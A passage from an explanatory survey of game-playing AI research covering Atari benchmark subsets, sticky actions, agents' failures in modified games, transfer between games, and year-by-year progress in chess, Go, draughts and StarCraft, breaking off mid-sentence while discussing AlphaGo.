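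In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) looked for a small set of games that could stand in for the full suite of 57. They collected published results for 62 algorithms and converted each human-normalised percentage *x* to log₁₀(1 + *x*), counting negative scores as 0. They then tried every set of five games, about four million sets. For each set, they calculated the weighted sum of scores that best predicted an algorithm's median over the full suite, and tested the prediction on algorithms left out of the calculation.

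| Games used | Variation explained (R²) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Name This Game | 0.864 | 27.4% |
| Best three | 0.976 | 13.7% |
| Best five (Atari-5) | 0.984 | 10.4% |
| Best ten | 0.992 | 7.2% |
| Seven games from the first DQN paper | 0.756 | 38.9% |

The five games are Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. Name This Game alone predicts the median better than the seven games that DeepMind used to introduce DQN, which include Pong and Breakout. Pong predicts it poorly because most algorithms reach the game's maximum score.

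Aitchison and colleagues estimate that one run of Rainbow on all 57 games would cost about $36,000 at standard cloud prices, and the five games in Atari-5 cost less than a tenth of that. But an error of 10% is too large to rank algorithms with close scores. IQN's true median is 237% and Rainbow's is 227%, while the Atari-5 estimates are 215% and 225%, which reverses their order. On four algorithms from a paper outside the original data, the estimates were on average 19% off, but all were too low by a similar proportion, so the ranking was correct except for one near-tie.

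The 57 games clearly amount to far fewer than 57 independent tests. Suppose a new agent beats an old one in 40 of the 57. If the games were independent and the agents equally good, the new agent would win 40 or more about 0.2% of the time. If the suite amounted to ten independent tests, the same success rate would mean 7 wins out of 10, and equally good agents would produce that or better 17% of the time.

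Atari-5 predicts the median score, which is insensitive to the games where most algorithms fail, so its accuracy doesn't imply that Atari contains only five tests. When Aitchison and colleagues tried to predict the score in every game separately, five games explained 71.5% of the variation in log-scores and ten explained 80%. Some of the correlation between games comes from the algorithms, since one with more training or a better design tends to improve in many games at once. Two games can therefore have correlated scores even if they require different skills.

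Some overlap comes from the games themselves. The most strongly correlated pair is Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, two maze games with very similar rules. At the other extreme, algorithms that do well in Alien tend to do worse in Skiing, with a correlation of −0.51. The five games are also poor predictors of scores in games that need long exploration before the first reward, and Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing those separately.

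## Why a curve belongs to one version of one game

Two environments can share the name of a game and still produce different learning curves. The curve can change with how often the agent earns points, how often it can act, which actions it can choose, when an episode ends and whether chance plays a part. For a language model, it can also change with the harness.

### Settings that shape the curve

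In Breakout, an agent that moves at random soon hits a brick. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a maze of underground rooms, the first point may take thousands of actions. Researchers call such rewards sparse. An Atari joystick has nine positions, each with or without the button pressed, which makes 18 possible actions. If the first point required just ten correct choices in a row, random play would need about 3.6 trillion attempts on average, but a standard run of 200 million frames allows only 50 million decisions.

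In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) reviewed how researchers test agents on Atari games and ran new tests. DQN's curve for Montezuma's Revenge is almost flat because the agent occasionally earned points but never learned to earn them consistently. Agent57 later passed the human reference score in the same game, so DQN's flat curve doesn't mean that learning programs can't play it well.

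A rising curve can also mislead. In Pitfall!, random play is more likely to lose points than to win them, and many simple agents learn to stand still. Their curves climb to zero because they stop losing points.

Frame skipping means repeating each chosen action for several frames, usually four or five. It makes learning easier, but the agent can't react to anything that happens during those frames. The length of the skip also changes how much practice the agent gets. Over the same number of frames, an agent with a skip of five makes 20% fewer decisions than one with a skip of four.

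The learning curve also depends on the action set. Freeway needs only up, down and no movement. Some researchers give the agent just these three actions, while others give it all 18, so it has to learn that most of them are duplicates.

Researchers also end episodes at different points. They set different time limits, which can decide whether an agent beats a world record, and they treat lost lives differently. In games with several lives, DeepMind ended DQN's training episodes whenever the agent lost a life. This can teach an agent to avoid dying, but it can also lower the agent's score. Machado and colleagues recommend ending the episode when the game is over instead.

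### Memorised moves and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and at first the standard research software had none either. In almost all games, every episode began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same score. An agent could therefore do well by memorising a sequence of actions, without using the screen.

Centipede, a shooting game, requires even less. Pushing the joystick up and to the right while firing, in every frame, scores 12,890 points. DQN scored 8,390 and the human tester scored 11,963, so repeating this one action gives a human-normalised score above 100%.

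Machado and colleagues used a program called the Brute to show how well a program can score by memorising. The Brute stores the sequences of actions it has tried, repeats the best one so far and occasionally varies it at random. Because the game itself has no randomness, one try is enough to learn what a sequence scores. In an earlier test, the Brute outscored the best learning method of its time in 45 of 55 games.

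Their remedy, called sticky actions, makes the controls slightly unreliable. In each frame, the software carries out the agent's chosen action with probability 1 − *ς* and repeats the previous action with probability *ς*, which they set at 0.25. A new action takes effect at once 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time, and two or more frames late 6% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame, or less than 6 milliseconds.

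An agent that responds to the screen can correct for such delays, but one that replays a memorised sequence can't. The chance that 20 changes of action all happen on time is only 0.3%. These are the average scores after 50 million frames:

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
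| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, its scores fell by 96% and 90% respectively, while DQN's barely changed. Across 60 games, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* found that sticky actions lowered DQN's scores only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong. This is good evidence that DQN was not just replaying a fixed sequence of actions.

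Sticky actions have since become common in Atari research, so many recent curves come from a slightly different environment than those of 2015. Sticky actions don't stop the Centipede strategy, however, because repeating the previous action makes no difference when all the actions are the same. They also leave the layout, colours and opponents exactly as they were in training.

### Trained agents in changed games

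A more demanding test is to change the game after training and let the agent play without further learning. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) did this with Breakout in *Schema Networks*. They trained A3C, a deep-learning agent that plays several copies of a game at once, for 200,000 frames on the standard game. They trained their own system, the Schema Network, for 100,000 frames on a smaller version. It learns rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball hits the paddle, and uses them to plan. Both systems received information about the objects on the screen.

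| Version of Breakout | A3C | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | not measured | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network performed well with the higher paddle and the wall. A3C's low scores are harder to interpret. Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on standard Breakout, so the size of the drop is unknown. Even though the scores come from only the best two of its five runs, A3C may not have learned standard Breakout very well either, since 200,000 frames is less than an hour of play.

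Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, ran a better-controlled test using the extra modes that designers added to many Atari games to entertain players. They trained DQN for 50 million frames on a game's default mode and tested it on other modes. For comparison, they trained new networks on each of those modes for the same number of frames.

| Game and change | Trained on the default mode | Trained on the changed mode |
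|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars vary their speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, more and faster vehicles | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| HERO, play starts at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43 | 68 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 754 |

DQN scored 31.4 in ordinary Freeway and lost half that score when some of the cars sped up and slowed down. Going up and avoiding the cars works in every mode, but DQN had evidently learned a narrower strategy.

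Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agent every 500,000 frames during training. On the modes with faster traffic, its score rose and then fell as the agent adapted more closely to the default mode. The same run therefore produced a curve that showed progress on the default mode and curves that eventually declined on the faster ones.

The network had still learned something reusable. Farebrother and colleagues repeated the training with two standard precautions against overfitting, penalising large weights and randomly switching off parts of the network. This raised the score with variable-speed cars from 15.8 to 20.6, but lowered the score with hidden bricks. When they continued training on the faster traffic, the network reached 20.2 after 10 million frames, whereas new networks had averaged 4.8 after 50 million. An agent can fail in a changed game at first and still learn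 it much faster than a new agent would. These results do not show whether the same head start extends to entirely different games.

### Easier games that defeat the agents

An agent may do badly in a changed game simply because the new version is harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore concentrated on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty alone. They made the changes by overwriting values in the game's memory while it ran. The agents had trained only on the original games, and most had trained for 200 million frames.

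These are the scores before and after the change for DQN and for IMPALA, an agent with a more elaborate network:

| Game | Change | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Pong | Opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
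| Star Gunner | Flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

In the original Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work had found that agents rely on this clue. In a modified version where the opponent stops moving, the clue is useless, and DQN goes from winning by 19 points to losing by 15.

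Blüml and colleagues also recruited about 130 people for 15 games, with at least eight people per game. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, was tested on it for another 15 minutes, and then played the changed version for 15 minutes. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist, and fell more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep-learning agents did worse.

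Agents that received a description of the objects instead of the raw image were mostly unaffected by colour changes, but they still failed after most changes to the gameplay.

The comparison has some weaknesses. People always played the changed version last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. The Bank Heist change increased the rewards but added police cars that constantly chase the player, so it didn't really simplify the game. In Kangaroo, the mother kangaroo is supposed to reach her joey, but agents earn points by punching monkeys instead. Removing the monkeys takes those points away, so the collapse has as much to do with what the agents learned from the scoring as with their ability to adapt. None of this explains the result in Breakout, where the only change was the colour of the paddle and ball.

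### Whether the test is fair

Arguably, nothing in these agents' training rewarded generalisation. In ordinary Pong, a policy that follows the opponent's paddle may earn as many points as one that follows the ball. A human player, by contrast, already knows about balls and paddles from experience outside the game. The usual Atari benchmark tests whether one algorithm can learn many games, with a separate network for each, so an agent's failure in an altered Pong doesn't count against the algorithm if it can learn that version by training on it.

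This reply defends the algorithm well, but it doesn't justify claims about the trained agent. Saying that an agent "plays Pong at human level" suggests that it could cope with a lazier opponent, as people can. The reply also implies that agents should generalise better if their training includes more variety.

### Training on many levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with CoinRun, a platform game they wrote for the purpose. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they like. In each level, the agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin on the far right without touching any obstacles. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels, always for 256 million steps, and then tested them on levels they had never seen. With the better of two network designs, the agents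 completed these shares of the levels:

| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | −0.2 |

The agents trained on only 100 levels have the highest training scores but fail a third of new levels. Training on more levels almost completely closes the gap between training and new levels, but the number needed depends on the game. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones, and they needed 128,000 to close the gap.

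*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with generated levels, including CoinRun. The agents trained for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. They overfitted to small sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, once the set was large enough, adding levels raised the training score too, possibly because practice on easy levels prepared the agents for harder ones.

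Another experiment imitated how agents usually train on Atari. The levels always came in the same order, and a single failure ended the episode, so agents rarely got past the 20th level. In most of the games, they became competent at the first several levels. Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Cobbe and colleagues call the earlier improvement "an illusion of meaningful progress". They consider sticky actions a superficial remedy because the agent still meets nearly identical situations.

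Randomness can nevertheless help. In CoinRun with 500 training levels, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training improved its results on new levels more than any of the usual precautions against overfitting did, according to Cobbe and colleagues.

Even when an agent scores as well on new levels as on old ones, this is limited evidence that it has learned the intended goal, because the same generator produces both. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that runs right and avoids obstacles will do as well as one that looks for the coin, on old and new levels alike. Blüml and colleagues likewise point out that training on varied levels doesn't prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal.

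### What a rising training curve certifies

A rising training curve is good evidence that an algorithm has learned to score more points in the exact environment it trained in. If that environment has sticky actions, the learned behaviour also tolerates small timing errors. If every episode uses a newly generated level, as with CoinRun's unlimited set of levels, the curve is also evidence of skill on other levels of the same kind.

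The training curve can't show whether the agent would cope with a new colour, a slower opponent or a rearranged maze. To find that out, researchers need a second curve that plots the agent's scores on versions it never trains on, measured at intervals during training. In Freeway, a researcher who watched only the training curve would have kept the final network, although an earlier one handled faster traffic better.

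## Whether learning some games helps with others

A DQN network trained on ordinary Freeway can learn the version with faster traffic much sooner than an untrained network can, but these are two versions of the same game. Whether practice at one game helps with a different game depends on what the system reuses. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between reusing learning algorithms, trained weights and interfaces.

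AlphaZero had a separate network for each game, so nothing it learned about chess could affect how it played Go. DreamerV3 uses one configuration for more than 150 tasks, but it also learns a separate policy for each. Such results show that a learning algorithm, the procedure that turns experience into weights, can work on many tasks, but they don't show that any trained agent can.

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. If one network plays many games, practice at one game changes the weights it uses for the others, so skill can carry over.

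The interface determines what the agent receives and what it can do. A network whose input is a list of chess pieces can't use the screen image from Doom. Many recent agents play from the screen image with a keyboard and mouse, as a person would, so the same weights can run on almost any computer game. A common interface doesn't give an agent any skill, but it lets the agent try the skills it has in other games.

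### Reading transfer from learning curves

Transfer is better or faster performance on one game because of training on another. Showing the "because" requires a control, usually an identical network that learns the new game from scratch. Here are two invented learning curves for the same new game:

| Hours on the new game | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, trained from scratch | 0 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 80 |
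| Score, trained on other games first | 15 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 80 |

The second agent's earlier training gave it a 15-point higher start and a steeper early slope, so it reaches 50 points in half the time, but both agents finish at 80. A higher start, a steeper early slope, and a higher final level can each occur without the others. If the earlier training took 100 hours, the second agent used far more experience in total, which is worthwhile only if the same training helps with many games.

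Transfer is negative when the earlier training makes an agent worse than the control. For example, an agent that has learned to run forward in every earlier game may keep falling off platforms where it should stand still.

Many recent studies test an agent on a new game without letting it practise that game first, which is called a zero-shot test. This measures only the start of the learning curve. Most of these agents are built from vision-language models, which have already learned from large amounts of text and images. To find out what the game training added, researchers also need to test the same model without that training, as a control.

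### Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer

Two systems from 2022 popularized research on single networks that play many games. One of them, DeepMind's Gato, used the same set of weights to play Atari games, caption images, control a robot arm and perform hundreds of other tasks. This showed that one network could hold many skills, but not that learning one skill improved another.

Experiments with Google's Multi-Game Decision Transformer came closer to testing transfer. Researchers trained it on recordings of other agents playing 41 Atari games and held out five more. After further training on a small amount of data from each held-out game, it did better than networks without the earlier training. However, the held-out games shared a console, screen format and joystick with the training games, and many Atari shooting and maze games resemble one another.

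### Close relatives of the training game

An "unseen" game can still closely resemble the one an agent trained on. *Lumine* (2025) presents an agent trained in Genshin Impact, an open-world adventure game. Without further training, the agent completed 100-minute missions in Wuthering Waves and the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail. Wuthering Waves closely resembles Genshin Impact. Honkai: Star Rail has turn-based combat, but it comes from the same studio as Genshin Impact and has similar menus and quest markers. Completing a chapter also doesn't show how much the Genshin training contributed, because the underlying vision-language model could already read on-screen instructions.

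Its successor, Lumine 2, used 134 games and more than 10,000 hours of play. Its tests included some unseen games and an unseen expansion of a game. An expansion adds areas and quests but keeps the controls and most of the rules, so success on one is closer to coping with new levels than to learning a new game.

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) introduces an agent built on Gemini that follows instructions in many 3D games. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) credits it with generalising to virtual worlds it had not seen. SIMA 2 has also practised in worlds generated by another model, Genie 3, with Gemini evaluating its success. The scenery in such worlds can vary almost without limit, but most involve walking, looking around and picking things up.

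### New games that need familiar skills

A better test is to change the software, the artwork and the tasks together. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language-model agent to write 41 small Roblox games. The agent also wrote programs that play these games expertly by reading hidden information such as enemy positions. They then trained a game-playing agent, Script2Play, to imitate 123.4 hours of this play and 26.9 hours of similar play in Minecraft. Script2Play's only inputs are the current screen image and a written instruction.

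Liu and colleagues tested Script2Play on five Unreal Engine 5 games it had never trained on. It averaged 0.640 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.473 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.361 for GameScaling, an agent trained on 1,600 hours of human play. Script2Play led in four of the five games, but in Scene Escape it scored 0.420 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.720.

The engine was new to Script2Play, but the skills were not. Liu and colleagues had chosen its training games partly by estimating which skills public benchmarks require, and they picked the five test games to suit the kind of task it had trained on. In another experiment, they trained separate agents on different combinations of three skills and tested each agent on one unseen game per skill:

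| Skills in training | Monster Shoot (combat) | Obstacle Run (traversal) | Last Stand (dodging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random play) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Combat | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Traversal | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Dodging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Combat and traversal | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Combat and dodging | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Traversal and dodging | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| All three | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

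An agent trained on combat could fight in an unfamiliar game, but one trained only on running, jumping and dodging never scored in Monster Shoot. Some results hint that one skill helps another. For example, adding traversal or dodging to combat training raised the combat score from 0.72 to 0.99. But with ten episodes per game, the combat-only agent's score is uncertain by about 0.25 either way, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

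Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Player-1*, found the same pattern in Minecraft. Their agent first imitated 16.4 hours of human play from 172 games and then practised by trial and error in 16 small synthetic games. They measured its success on 300 Minecraft tasks, with eight attempts at each:

| Stage of the 9-billion-parameter agent | Combat tasks | Harvesting tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
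| Original model (Qwen3.5) | 11.8% | 4.1% | 9.2% |
| After imitation | 12.5% | 6.6% | 10.5% |
| After practice in the synthetic games | 52.3% | 10.4% | 38.3% |

About 95% of the improvement in Minecraft from practice came from combat tasks. Five of the 16 practice games involve combat, and none involves mining or cutting down trees. The agent's imitation data included recordings of people playing Minecraft, but the practice games didn't include it, so comparing the agent's performance before and after practice is still a good test of whether practising other games helps.

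On a smaller set of 100 tasks, an agent that learned from practice alone levelled off at 16.7%, compared with 51.7% for one that had imitated people first.

Ouyang and colleagues also demonstrate the agent in Watch Dogs 2, where it walks through a city, finds a car and drives off. The agent was never trained on that game, but the recordings it imitated included Grand Theft Auto V and Cyberpunk 2077, in which players also walk and drive around cities. A single demonstration doesn't provide a success rate either.

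Game-TARS, an agent trained on about 22,000 hours of data, averaged 14.5 points across four maps based on the shooter Doom without training on them, according to Liu and colleagues, while Script2Play averaged 12.9 and GPT-5 averaged 11.3. Script2Play did better than Game-TARS on one of the maps and much worse on two. One of those two has health packs and ammunition to find, and an agent that sees only the current image can't remember where it has already looked. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested an agent on Doom-based maps in *GameWAM*, but its scores there aren't evidence of transfer because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it had trained on recordings of expert play from the same four maps.

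### Minecraft alone and more varied training

In one study, 1,600 hours of Minecraft did not make an AI better at other games, even though Minecraft includes exploring, building, fighting and crafting. Kaneko (2026) reports on the study in *なんでもやれる『マインクラフト』を1600時間分学んだAIは、「別のゲームも上手くなるのか」研究。上手くならない*, an article on the Japanese games site Automaton.

The study is probably *Scaling in Games* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the October 2026 paper on GameScaling, since the date, subject and 1,600 hours match. TechNode's *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games through keyboard and mouse* (2026) describes eight models with 800 million to 27 billion parameters, made by further training Qwen3.5 models on gameplay. Their demonstrations include Minecraft, Doom and escape rooms.

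Ouyang and colleagues tested two versions of the largest GameScaling model, labelled S1 and S3:

| Model | Minecraft tasks completed | GameWorld tasks completed | Doom-based maps (scaled score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameScaling 27B, S1 | 21.9% | 3.9% | −0.01 |
| GameScaling 27B, S3 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, no added game training | 9.2% | 10.4% | 0.30 |

GameWorld is a set of 170 tasks in 34 browser games. The two GameScaling versions, S1 and S3, perform almost equally in Minecraft but very differently elsewhere. If S1 trained on Minecraft alone and S3 on several worlds, this is the result Kaneko describes. If the labels mark stages of training instead, the gap could have other causes. S1 also did worse outside Minecraft than a Qwen3.5 model a third of its size. This suggests negative transfer, although the right comparison would be with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model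 it was made from.

Liu and colleagues provide a clearer test of training on Minecraft alone. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only their own 26.9 hours of Minecraft play and compared it with an agent trained on about 145 hours of human play. The first agent completed 45.9% of the tasks in a Minecraft benchmark, and the second completed 31.5%. On the five Unreal Engine games, the first averaged 0.028 and the second 0.023. In Last Stand, the first agent scored 0.07, slightly below random play.

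Both agents had learned a fair amount about Minecraft but could use almost none of it in other games. Script2Play's more varied training may explain only part of the difference between their results and its 0.640, because it also had more than five times as much data and a newer underlying model.

Ouyang and colleagues isolated the effect of variety by changing the number of games while keeping practice at 25,600 episodes. Success on the smaller set of Minecraft tasks was 17.7% before practice, 39.3% after practice in two games and 51.7% after practice in 16. Variety clearly helped, although two games gave nearly two-thirds of the improvement seen with 16. More games may also help because a larger set is more likely to include the skills needed in Minecraft.

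*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) finds a similar benefit for models that predict the next image of a game instead of playing it. The models trained on 2 to 20 games and then on 1,000 moves of human play in each of five new games. The share of changed squares that the models got wrong fell from 35.2% to 31.5% as the number of training games rose to eight, and levelled off after that. The share of images with any error kept falling up to 20 games. More than two recordings of each game made little difference.

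Before they received any examples from the new games, none of these models predicted more than 3% of the images perfectly, however many games they had trained on. A zero-shot test would therefore have shown almost no transfer, although the earlier training helped the models learn from the new examples. The experiment used only one training seed, and the researchers had tuned the method on the same five games.

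### When one game gets in the way of another

Training on several games can also hurt performance. In the experiment with three skills, adding traversal to dodging lowered the score in Last Stand from 0.74 to 0.43, as the agents kept moving forward and fell sooner. Adding traversal also halved the share of training spent on dodging, but adding combat did the same without lowering the score, so the drop probably came from the habit of moving forward rather than from less dodging practice.

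The same conflict can arise inside one game. In Minecraft, moving the mouse turns the player's head, but when a menu is open it moves a pointer. In *HiSTEVE 1.0*, Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the updates that each kind of task made to the weights of a shared network during training. Updates from menu tasks and movement tasks agreed less than updates from tasks of the same kind. Where two updates are opposed, a change that improves one skill makes the other worse. They kept most of the network shared but gave the two kinds of task separate symbols for mouse movement and a few separate weights.

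An average can hide a lower score on some maps. On ten Doom-based maps, practice in the synthetic games raised Player-1's overall score from 0.44 to 0.69, but its score on the maps that combine movement and combat fell from 0.53 to 0.30.

Game training can also damage abilities outside games. Ouyang and colleagues found that the 9-billion-parameter GameScaling models scored 17% and 19% on a set of text tests, compared with 63% for the original Qwen3.5. Player-1 scored 62%, so the loss is avoidable.

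### Near and far transfer

Near transfer is transfer between games that share controls and important skills, such as two shooters. Far transfer is transfer between games with little in common, such as Minecraft and Go. The evidence for near transfer is now good, and the gains can be large even when the artwork and the game engine are new. None of these studies establishes far transfer.

The most promising evidence of broader transfer comes from *Game2Player* (2026). Its agents gained more than 20 percentage points in average progress on GameWorld over the Qwen3.5 models they were built from, although GameWorld shares no games or tasks with their training set. The 9-billion-parameter agent reached 53.1%, compared with 34.5% for Player-1 at the same size. GameWorld's 34 games are varied enough that a single shared skill is unlikely to explain such a gain. But they may share genres with the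 training games, and the agents may also have become better at using the keyboard and mouse in general, which is useful but different from understanding unfamiliar rules.

NitroGen, the most broadly trained of these agents, learned from 40,000 hours of gameplay videos from more than 1,000 games (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026). *NitroGen* reports a relative improvement of up to 52% on unseen games over models trained from scratch, which are the right kind of control. The 52% is the best case, and because it is relative, a rise in success from 20% to about 30% would qualify. With more than 1,000 games in training, a new game is also likely to closely resemble one of them.

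Without further training, NitroGen failed all 2,400 of its attempts at Minecraft tasks in tests by Ouyang and colleagues. The tests put it at a disadvantage because it chooses gamepad actions from the image alone and can't follow written instructions. Still, the contrast suggests that its broad training helps it more in learning a game than in playing one without further training.

Training on other games may not be the best preparation for a new game. On the Minecraft benchmark that Liu and colleagues used, the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon completed 82.7% of the tasks, compared with 69.6% for Script2Play and 64.5% for Game-TARS. Gemini's training data may well include text and video about Minecraft, so its lead is not evidence of far transfer, but it does show that a high score in a new game can come from knowledge the agent did not gain by playing.

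## How the pace of progress over the years differs between games

Between one point on a year-by-year curve and the next, programmers try new methods on faster computers, often with more funding. The slope reflects all of these changes together, so a steeper curve for one game than for another doesn't show that the first game is easier for machines.

### Chess and Go before deep learning

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) tried to separate these causes. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. The main evidence is the Swedish rating list, where the top program's year-end rating rose at that rate from 1985 to 2007. A separate estimate from 1994 gave about 40 points a year since 1960. At 50 points a year, the best program would score about 57% against the previous year's best and 95% against the best from ten years earlier.

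Go programs improved by an average of about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a unit of handicap, so a player nine stones weaker than an opponent can start with nine stones on the board and have an even game. Part of the evidence comes from the Ing Challenge, which offered prizes to the best program for beating strong young players with smaller and smaller handicaps. The record fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and stayed the same for another three, so the pace varied from year to year. Rates in stones can't be compared directly with rates in Elo points, because no fixed number of Elo points corresponds to one stone.

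Grace attributes roughly half of the progress in both chess and Go to hardware. The method is to measure how much stronger the same program becomes on a faster computer, then subtract that gain from the total improvement. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of the chess program Belle against one another and found that searching one move deeper added around 200 rating points, though less above a rating of 2,000. A computer needs to be about six times as fast to search that extra move. In Go, doubling the computation added about 100 points, again with diminishing returns.

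For chess, "half" is a very rough figure. In 2008 the Swedish list moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average rating rose by 120 points. The cores and the operating system probably explain at least 90 of those points, which leaves no more than 30 for the doubling in speed. Chess forums estimate that a doubling adds 60 points. If processors doubled in speed every two years, speed alone would have added 30 points a year by the forums' estimate, but at most 15 by the estimate from the Swedish list.

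The top of the Swedish list rose even more than the average that year because a new program, Deep Rybka 3, arrived with the new computers. Two other lists that kept their old hardware also jumped, so part of the gain came from better software. Some movements in these curves don't reflect playing strength. In 2012 the leading programs on one list all lost about 200 points at once, almost certainly because the organisers changed how they calculated ratings.

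Whether progress is speeding up depends on what the vertical axis measures. Grace points out that as a program's speed repeatedly doubles, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its Elo rating rises linearly.

### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts asked how long programs took to pass from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players:

| Game | Starting point | End point | Years |
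|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, a program rated about 800 | 2006, Rybka's rating passes the human record | 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956, a television demonstration | 1994, Chinook takes the world title | 38 |
| Go | before 1987, according to informed guesses | 2017, AlphaGo beats Ke Jie | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998, the game's release | 2018, AlphaStar beats a strong professional | 21 |

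The dates don't support the apparent conclusion that AI took less than half as long to cross the human range in StarCraft as in chess. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) counts from the game's release because programmers who write StarCraft bots thought a program could have beaten a new player even then. Programmers in 1998 already had that year's computers and four decades of AI research to build on. The end point is also easier to reach than in chess, since AlphaStar's opponent seems to have finished 13th in that year's professional standings. And AlphaStar played StarCraft II, which came out in 2010, so the crossing took eight years if counted from that release.

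The figure for Go is a minimum, because Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found no good record of when programs reached beginner level, only that they were probably past it by 1987. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports a similar difficulty, because researchers test some programs only against experts. The date of a game's first program is easier to establish, and counting from that date gives 43 years for draughts (1951 to 1994) and 49 for both chess (1957 to 2006) and Go (1968 to 2017). This removes most of the difference between the board games.

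Choosing the end points also takes judgement. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and using that date would shorten the crossing to 40 years. AI Impacts uses 2006 because winning one match doesn't prove that a program has the higher rating. For Go, Grace reasons from a later version of AlphaGo that won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. If the older version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the newer one should win more than half. This assumes that gaps in strength add up as they do in Elo.

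In draughts, the date when AI reached the top of the human range depends on one player, Marion Tinsley. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), Chinook became champion after six draws with Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. Tinsley was far better than any other player, so a program could have passed the second-best human considerably earlier.

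The width of the human range matters as much as the dates. In chess, the range runs from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the highest rating a person has reached. Programs improved by about 43 points a year across this range. At that pace, they would need 49 years to reach the top from beginner level, 33 from the level of an average player (1,500) and 16 from that of a professional (2,200). The number of years AI took to go from "human level" to beating the champion therefore depends on which human's level is the starting point. Outside games, AI Impacts (2020) found that programs for labelling photographs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

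Chess programs improved about as fast after reaching the level of the human champion as before. The best rating rose from 2,902 in 2006 to 3,558 in 2020, or about 47 points a year. In draughts, by contrast, researchers worked out in 2007 how either side can force a draw from the starting position, so programs could improve no further against a perfect opponent.

### How surprising AlphaGo was

AlphaGo's 5–0 win over the European champion, Fan Hui, looked like a sudden break in the slow progress of Go programs. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, argued on the eve of the match with Lee Sedol that one should first allow for hardware, data and effort. The hardware differed enormously:

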